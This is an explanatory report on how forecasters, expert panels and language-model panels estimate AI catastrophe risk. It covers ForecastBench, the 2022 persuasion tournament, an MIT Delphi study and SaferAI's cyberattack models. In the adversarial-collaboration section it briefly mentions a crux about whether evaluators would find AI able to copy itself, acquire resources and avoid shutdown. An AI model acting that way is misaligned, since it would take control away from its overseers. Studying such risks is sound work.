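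On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* stood at 73%, but only about six people had traded on it. Unlike the market price, an estimate from a panel of six experts would have come with reasons.

### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026, AI systems likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuously updated set of forecasting questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A year or so earlier, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better).

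Each round has 500 questions, half about data series such as share prices and half from forecasting sites and prediction markets. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains how the benchmark compares forecasters who answered different questions. For market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's, then converts the result to a scale on which always answering 50% would score about 50 and perfect forecasts would score 100. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

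Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human score is out of date and too low. The score comes from 39 superforecasters who answered once in July 2024, working largely alone, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and update their answers. The tournament data support this objection, since teamwork and later forecasts were both associated with better scores. Good Judgment also argues that many of the questions are easy to answer from databases, and that AI systems may copy market prices. In an earlier test, one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

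The superforecasters had also seen market prices, and Dominus calculated that a forecaster who just repeated the price shown would have scored 70.9. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which should resolve the complaint about the old baseline, but perhaps not the one about teamwork.

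Other results also suggest that the best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters. In August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament that was still running. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a superforecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks language models are now close to top forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that they couldn't compete. But Good Judgment points out that professional forecasters have beaten AI systems in all of Metaculus's quarterly competitions.

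AI forecasters could make repeated estimates of AI risk much cheaper, and the Forecasting Research Institute already runs a public dashboard of them. But even if they match superforecasters on short-term questions, their accuracy on long-term ones would be just as uncertain. The tournament selected superforecasters for their skill over a few months, and they have so far tended to underestimate AI progress. The AI systems' scores may also depend on seeing market prices. When ForecastBench ran its own basic models without market prices, they scored 51.5 on market questions, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With the prices, they scored 68.1. More elaborate systems can search for evidence themselves, but they would still have no reliable market price for an AI catastrophe in 2050.

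## Whether argument and track records settle disputes about AI risk

In 2022, researchers brought superforecasters and AI experts together to debate threats to humanity over the rest of the century. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months, while AI experts know more about the technology. So far, neither group has persuaded the other. A clearly better record on short-range forecasts might have shown which group to believe, but neither group has one yet.

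### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or climate change. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run it, described the design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

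Participants first made private forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and everyone revised again. Finally, participants saw other teams' forecasts and could change their own again. This is close to a four-round Delphi study with open discussion. The organisers had spent about six months defining the questions, including about three pages on what counted as an AI catastrophe, so the two sides probably had the same events in mind.

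The institute paid for persuasion as well as accuracy. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. For short-range questions, the organisers set money aside to reward accurate forecasters in 2024 and 2030. For long-range questions, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say (reciprocal scoring), because a small bonus in 2100 would motivate nobody. According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the forecasts, people typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

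The table shows the median forecasts for events before 2100.

| Event before 2100 | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction (first private forecast) | 6% | 0.5% |
| AI causes human extinction (final forecast) | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years (final forecast) | 12% | 2% |
| A natural cause, such as an asteroid, wipes out humanity (final forecast) | 0.004% | about the same |

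The experts halved their estimate of extinction from AI, which cut the gap from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6. But the superforecasters also lowered their estimate, when they should have raised it if the two groups had been persuading each other. The experts' estimate went from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times. This ratio is the relevant measure for anyone who multiplies the probability by the harm from a catastrophe, and Clancy's results depended heavily on which group's figures he used.

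Karger puts little weight even on the drop in the experts' forecasts. It was statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which is doubtful because the experts had spent months discussing them. News about AI safety may also have reassured some experts. A comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so some of the change could reflect who stayed. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

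Changing how the question was asked had a much larger effect, at least on the general public. The institute asked several hundred people recruited online for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. When it then showed the same people the probabilities of some rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million. Karger found that several of them were picking the lowest number available, so the second figure isn't necessarily better. By 2024 nobody had tried this on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities.

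### The adversarial collaboration

Participants partly blamed the format for the lack of change in views. In the comments on the announcement, one recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten their own reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated arguments. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, found some excellent but said others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

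The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. This project had fewer people, a single topic and much more contact. The institute described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and Josh Rosenberg, who led the project, and his colleagues later published a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

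Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended the concerned participants, as had members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom see AI as a grave threat. Over eight weeks, the two groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and questioned outside experts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

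The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since GPT-4's release, not to the discussions. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement.

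Much of the work went into looking for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important, because a forecaster's present estimate already averages over both possible answers. If *R* is the catastrophe and *C* is the crux event:

P(*R*) = P(*C*) × P(*R* given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*R* given not *C*)

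One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate from 0.1% to about 1%, but they thought it only about 1% likely. Without the finding, their estimate would fall to 0.09% by the formula, so they were about 99% sure that the answer would hardly change their estimate. The concerned group thought the finding more likely and would have been reassured if it did not come.

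This crux would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The project did not measure the combined effect of several cruxes, which could be larger if they resolved the same way. People may also be wrong about how they would react, and Karger knew of no good data on whether forecasters can predict their own changes of mind.

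Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. The concerned group would follow AI safety researchers and the sceptics would follow superforecasters, but both gave much less weight to the other side's experts. The institute thinks this is probably because people expect trusted colleagues who change their minds to have learned something, though it could not rule out simple deference.

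The two groups agreed on more than their risk estimates for 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. They differed mostly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

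Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't reliably end in agreement either. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% said someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### Explanations for the deadlock

The participants were far from a random sample. The organisers recruited through their professional networks and an open call on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection may also have hidden some disagreement. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were plainly wrong, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working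 on the risks to join.

Selection can explain why the groups started far apart, but it explains why they stayed apart only if the people who joined had unusually fixed opinions. That is believable for experts who had already spent years on AI risk, but less so for superforecasters, who had done well in earlier tournaments partly by revising their forecasts often.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Sceptics may be unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, but being worried could also lead people to read about safety. The adversarial collaboration is evidence against the first explanation, since 80 hours of study and debate raised the sceptics' median estimate by only 0.02 percentage points.

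Different starting assumptions are a better explanation. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't keep disagreeing if they have the same prior probabilities and their current beliefs are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic. Without it, even people who agree completely about the evidence can still disagree widely. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% learn something that both consider ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by ten, so the sceptic moves to 1% and the expert to 77%. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 76. To reach 25%, the sceptic would need evidence about 333 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

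The tournament results fit this account. Experts and superforecasters agreed about asteroids and other natural causes of extinction, where millions of years of history provide a base rate, but disagreed about AI, which has no base rate. People who were more worried about AI tended to be more worried about nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests a general belief about how fragile the world is. But Karger points out that someone might reasonably connect these risks, for example by expecting AI to make biological weapons easier to build.

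Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. They think people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt free to do so because the results could not embarrass them for decades. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for such questions because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Weak incentives probably did some harm. But someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only around 2050 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100, so the pattern doesn't show that people were careless.

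The two sides also wanted different kinds of evidence. The concerned group gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, such as the claim that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct and that AI could do the same to humans. The sceptics distrusted long chains of reasoning and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. They said they would take a demonstration of dangerous abilities seriously, which is why the METR question mattered to them. If so, even months of good arguments were unlikely to move them much.

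### What the 2025 scoring found

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

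The two groups tied overall, but the results differed considerably between some subjects. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
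|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Language models generally improved faster than expected, which affected the results of all four questions. Together, the results are therefore closer to the evidence from a single question, which would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the questions were independent, we could multiply their ratios, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

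On climate technology, the superforecasters came closer than the experts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. In both fields, the experts had predicted faster change than the superforecasters. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, so it's hard to say whether they understood AI better or were just more inclined to expect new technology to succeed.

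Pooling forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right group did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that always predicts no catastrophe would also have a perfect record so far.

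The institute had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about each risk were all close to zero. Short-range skill could still be relevant to long-range questions. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found that their short-range forecasts hardly differed, so their accuracy scores could not have differed much either. The scores also combine AI with subjects such as energy and bioweapons, which could hide a link between skill on AI questions and beliefs about AI risk.

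The substantive disagreements were about questions that will take decades to resolve. The experts gave a 25% chance that annual growth in the world economy would exceed 15% before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2–3%. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists, which experts thought 9% likely and superforecasters 1%. Even if one side's forecasts for 2030 prove clearly more accurate, that might not settle much about 2100. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting.

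### Forecasts of AI progress since 2024

AI has continued to outpace most forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself against about 18 months of results. Some of the predictions came from LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel on AI progress that Todd joined in August 2025.

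| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, in METR's tests | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
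| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's and still much too low. He had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027. In his assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months typically took six to eighteen months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme, was among the more accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described.

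These results should make readers cautious about superforecasters' views on the speed of AI progress, since the same error appeared in two sets of forecasts made about three years apart. But Todd chose which forecasts to compare and assessed his own work, and most of the misses come from a single surprise. In early 2025, forecasters couldn't tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and it did. Anyone who had always expected rapid progress, including people with a product to sell, would have scored well.

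Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, which matters for risk. Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration also distinguished what AI can do from its effects on the world. Progress in many AI abilities was not a strong crux for either group, so by their own account the sceptics could be badly wrong about benchmarks and still see little reason to raise their estimates of catastrophe. But if their low estimates rest partly on the belief that the world changes slowly, a run of surprises about AI is some evidence against that belief.

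### Delphi panels with two camps

Months of discussion produced almost no convergence between the two sides, even when participants could see other teams' forecasts, so herding, the critics' main worry about Delphi, was not the problem here. The students in Dalkey's and the Zurich experiments had been guessing at facts they had no stake in, whereas people with settled views on AI evidently don't treat a stranger's number as a reason to change their own. Their interest in what their peers will think suggests that they may still conform to their own side, which would keep the two camps apart.

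This also undermines the theory of errors, which assumes that the people who keep their answers are usually the better informed. In the adversarial collaboration, both camps kept their answers, which ended up more than 150 times apart, so at least one camp held firm for some reason other than being better informed.

With such a divided panel, the pooled figure depends mainly on who was invited. If twelve members say 0.12% and ten say 20%, the median is 0.12%, but replacing two of the sceptics with worried experts raises it to 20%. More rounds won't fix this, so organisers should report each camp's estimate separately. If a panel on AI catastrophe converges quickly, its members may have thought alike from the start or had no firm opinion.

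Discussion sometimes helped. Karger saw people revise a forecast after somebody pointed out a fact they had overlooked. Feedback rounds are best at this kind of correction, but a single exchange may be enough for it. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute surveyed 100 experts, with a possible second survey later, instead of holding another four-month debate.

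## What Delphi-style studies of AI risk have done and found

In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland used a Delphi study to ask experts directly how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has used much smaller panels to estimate how much AI helps criminals at each stage of a cyberattack. Lorenz and Fritz replaced the experts with language models, which makes extra rounds almost free. Few of these results provide much evidence about whether the later rounds improved the estimates.

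### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 people from 37 countries. Of the 826 people they invited from their own database and from participants' suggestions, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Nine participants worked for companies developing the most advanced AI. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than experts in general.

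The study covered 24 categories of risk, including fraud, loss of privacy and AI systems pursuing their own goals. Experts rated severity only in categories where they claimed expertise, so each category was rated by a different but overlapping group. The largest group had 163 members and the smallest, on environmental harm, had 34. The 21.5% figure for dangerous capabilities comes from about 120 people, who may have chosen that specialty because the risk worried them.

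For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. An expert who put 20 points on the last level estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe by September 2030. The table shows two of the ten kinds of harm that defined the levels.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
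| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

Other kinds of harm had no natural unit. For privacy, a "total surveillance state" counted as catastrophic. The experts spread their points twice, once assuming no new safeguards against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by governments and companies. The next table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity.

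| Risk | Experts in this area | No new safeguards | 95% interval | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

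On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. With new safeguards, they still gave five risks at least a 10% chance, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that typical severity scores clustered around "substantial", but that experts differed sharply over how many points to put on catastrophe.

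Some of this disagreement was about what the scale meant. In several comments, experts put the catastrophic threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by dividing $100 billion by five years, and said that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks had already passed it. Another expert pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for a year would count as a catastrophe, even if AI made society as a whole much better off. Another asked whether to measure harm against a world without AI. The scale also had a gap between levels, into which a loss of $50 billion would fall, because the researchers had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test without changing the level below it.

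A few such readings can change an average considerably. Suppose ten of a hundred experts count losses that are already happening and put the chance of catastrophe at 100%, while the other ninety think of a single disaster and put it at 3%. The median is 3%, but the mean is 12.7%, which would put the risk among the 18. Nobody knows how many experts read the scale each way. The comments come from the second and third rounds, so at least some of these differences persisted after the first round.

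### What the three rounds can show

The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three. Between rounds, the organisers showed them histograms of the group's answers, anonymous comments from other experts, and summaries of those comments. A language model wrote at least some of the summaries. The published example, on AI pursuing its own goals, presents both the worried and the sceptical experts' arguments, but using a model to write summaries still gives it some influence on the experts.

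The experts may have seen each other's severity estimates only once. Saeri and colleagues say that the second round presented the results of the first, but they label their example of severity feedback as round three and their example of vulnerability feedback as rounds two and three. If the labels are exact, the catastrophe figures reflect only one round of feedback, given in the last of the study's three rounds.

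The organisers also filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, which saved a great deal of work. For each risk, experts had to give ten severity figures and 28 ratings of how vulnerable or responsible various groups and industries were. The average expert claimed expertise in more than eight categories, and rating them all would take about 300 answers. Because it was easiest to leave the earlier answers unchanged, pre-filling probably reduces herding but encourages experts to anchor on their own first answers.

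Saeri and colleagues have made their data public but don't report how the severity estimates changed between rounds. Readers therefore can't tell from the published results whether the experts converged on the chance of catastrophe, or whether their average estimate rose or fell after they saw the feedback. If the average barely changed, the study was in effect a survey with comments. Readers would want to know the direction of any large change and whether the experts gave reasons for it.

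It is also unclear whether the averages include estimates from the 58 people who didn't finish. The paper's number of raters for each risk, from 34 to 163, matches the number who claimed expertise among all 272 experts, including those who left. The averages may therefore combine estimates revised after feedback with estimates from people who never saw any feedback.

The study did test for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility. It required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to match the median exactly (the supplement says 50%). Experts reached consensus on 81% of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" and on 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". However, the exact-match condition is easier to meet at the top of the scale, because a median of 5 means that at least half the answers are 5.

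The organisers did not apply this test to severity because, they said, it doesn't suit answers spread over five levels. That is reasonable, but they could still have reported the median of the experts' catastrophe estimates, or the range covering the middle half. The 21.5% is an average of differing opinions and shouldn't be described as a consensus.

The comments do show some experts responding to reasons. One raised a rating of regulators' responsibility "after further reflection". Another said other experts' input had shown that the companies deploying AI are primarily responsible for polluting the information ecosystem. Others explained why they thought the majority was wrong, and one wrote of a severity estimate, "I stand by my prior estimates." The researchers published only three to five selected excerpts per risk, so the excerpts can't show which response was more common.

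Saeri and colleagues caution that their figures are not calibrated frequencies, but the project's website presents them less carefully. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", and that such a probability would be intolerable and require action under most established risk management frameworks. That comparison requires at least roughly calibrated probabilities, but the conclusion may hold even if the experts overstated every risk tenfold. A 10% chance would then become 1%, and a regulator might well refuse to accept a 1% chance of a million deaths.

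### What the 24 figures add up to

One check on the panel's figures doesn't require waiting until 2030. The probabilities of several events add up to the number of them that should happen on average, even if the events are connected. Two fair coins glued together so that they always match still show one head per throw on average. The experts gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe and the other six more than 5%, so:

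expected number of catastrophic domains ≥ 18 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.05 = 2.1

The panel's figures therefore imply that the expected number of domains reaching catastrophe by 2030 is at least 2.1 of the 24 if nobody adds safeguards. Using the exact figures for the five risks in the table raises this minimum to 2.5. With pragmatic safeguards, the published figures still imply about 1.6 domains.

One event can count in several domains, so this doesn't mean two separate disasters. Saeri and colleagues give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which counts under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If people also blamed a failure of regulation and a race between developers, the same event would count in four domains. The researchers didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring a high one from the 18 figures.

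The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 depends on how much the domains overlap. If they were independent, it would be about 93%. If they overlapped as much as possible, it would be 21.5%, but any catastrophe would involve about twelve domains on average. The chance of no catastrophe by 2030 is therefore about 7% with independent domains and 78.5% with maximum overlap.

Even so, 2.1 is a lot. The forecast would be far more surprising if the experts were thinking of a million deaths than if they were adding up five years of fraud losses. The format may also have inflated the total. An expert who is unsure about a risk may put five points on the last level to avoid ruling it out, and doing that for all 24 risks implies an expected 1.2 catastrophic domains. Since each expert rated only some of the risks, few had reason to notice the total. Organisers could show each expert their own total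 and ask whether they believe it, which might correct more errors than showing them another histogram.

### SaferAI's studies of AI-enabled cyberattacks

SaferAI divides a risk into steps and asks experts about each one. Murray and colleagues explain that they need expert judgment because there is little data on harm that can be traced to AI. Their method gives the expected yearly loss as a product:

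expected loss = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The experts estimate each part for AI systems of increasing ability. The researchers define a system's ability by the hardest task it can solve in a benchmark such as Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They ask experts questions like "If criminals had an AI system that could solve this task, how often would their attacks succeed?"

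In its first study, published in March 2025, SaferAI asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker is to develop working malware with help from a language model, compared with 25% without it. Both panels answered the same questions over two rounds. According to Lorenz and Fritz, both gave higher estimates for more capable models, but one panel's estimates were consistently lower, and the panels' averages differed by 16.6 percentage points. Researchers rarely run the same elicitation on two groups, and this result suggests that the choice of experts can greatly affect the estimates, even for a narrow technical question.

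The second study used the IDEA protocol to estimate the risk from ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt data and demand payment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine agreed to take part. In each of the two rounds, every expert gave about 50 estimates with written reasons. The baseline without AI was ten criminal groups making 200 attacks each per year. For the most capable AI system in the study, the panel's second-round medians were 30 groups and 400 attacks each. Multiplying these medians gives 12,000 attacks per year instead of 2,000, without counting any change in how often attacks succeed or how much damage they do.

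Unlike the 272-expert study, this one has a published measure of change between rounds. Lorenz and Fritz analysed the individual answers and found that the spread within the panel fell from 0.73 to 0.55 on their measure, or by about a quarter. Only 0.6% of the experts' written explanations mentioned the feedback or the panel's average, so the explanations don't show whether the experts learned something or just followed the group. Nobody can check whether the estimates became more accurate as they converged, because no one knows the true figures.

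Experts also still disagreed a good deal after feedback. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers varied much more than estimates of probabilities, and they varied most for the most capable AI systems. Probabilities can't go above 100%, which may explain part of the difference. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

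Errors in the parts multiply, so an expert who overestimates each of the four parts by half gets an expected loss about five times too high. Dividing a risk into steps makes it easier to see where two experts disagree, but it doesn't by itself make the total reliable, and SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. Its models estimate yearly dollar losses from particular kinds of attack, so they give no probability of an AI catastrophe to compare with the MIT figures.

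SaferAI built nine such models, covering attacks from phishing to state espionage. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of them, because a panel takes weeks or months. For all nine, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five security experts, and a human specialist checked its estimates for implausible values. The researchers ran only one round, because a second had made little difference to quality in early trials.

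On the ransomware model, where both kinds of panel gave estimates, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70% lower gives a total about eleven times lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the language model's. It is unknown which panel was closer to the truth.

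In two of the nine models, the AI systems available in October 2025 appeared to reduce the expected harm from criminals or spies. The researchers attribute this partly to the language model's estimates that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow, symmetrical ranges it gave. The original ranges had a long tail of very large losses, and cutting off such a tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

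### Language models as the panel

Lorenz and Fritz tested language-model panels more systematically. Their method, Scalable Delphi, gives one model several invented identities, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and has another copy of the model write the feedback between rounds. Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 cost $10.94 and took about eleven minutes.

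Because nobody knows the correct answers to the risk questions, Lorenz and Fritz used three indirect tests. They checked whether the panels could estimate quantities with known answers, whether the panels' estimates improved with more evidence, and whether they agreed with human experts. They also examined the panels' written reasons. A panel that failed the first two tests would be unreliable, but one that passed could still be wrong about the risk questions.

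The known answers were AI agents' success rates on three cybersecurity benchmarks. For the two most advanced models, the panels' estimates correlated with these rates at between 0.91 and 0.98. Part of this correlation was easy to achieve on one of the benchmarks, BountyBench, because agents fix security holes far more often than they find them. Using the average for each type of task as the estimate gave a correlation of 0.79. When Lorenz and Fritz compared agents within each type of task, the panels' correlation fell to 0.71.

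The test of evidence used the same questions. With the names of the agents and benchmarks hidden, the correlations were 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40, so the panels were mostly guessing. With full information, the correlations rose to 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92, mostly because the panels learned which agent was which. The models did not seem to be reciting results from their training data, since their errors on Cybench were about three to four times as large when they had to recall the results without seeing how other agents had scored.

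The models' estimates agreed well with those of human experts on familiar questions and less well on unfamiliar ones. On SaferAI's malware questions, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, much less than the two human panels differed from each other. Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the same panel by 12.8 points. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, both models' median estimates were about half the specialists' median (65 millimetres against 120). For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

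None of these results test an estimate of catastrophe. On the questions with known answers, the panels could see how similar agents had performed and place the missing one between them. One explanation for an estimate of about 30% was that the agent was weaker than a model that scored 60% and stronger than one that scored 22.5%. There are no comparable AI catastrophes to use in this way. The correlations are also of little use for judging whether probabilities are too high overall. If the true rates are 10, 20 and 40% and a panel estimates 20, 40 and 80%, the correlation is a perfect 1. Lorenz and Fritz could rule out such errors on the benchmarks by measuring the gap between estimates and true rates, but nobody can do that for the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Agreement with human experts is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the experts' own estimates are accurate.

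The benchmark test doesn't show whether feedback helps either, because the panels answered those questions only once. But in the ransomware study, feedback clearly made one estimate worse. The researchers asked for the average ransom that victims pay, and the background material gave a typical payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance that a victim pays at all. In the Claude panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied these and started from about $165,000, which was not what the question meant. The fifth started from $550,000 and estimated $575,000. After the feedback showed a panel average of $254,000, the fifth estimate fell to $275,000, with the explanation, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom."

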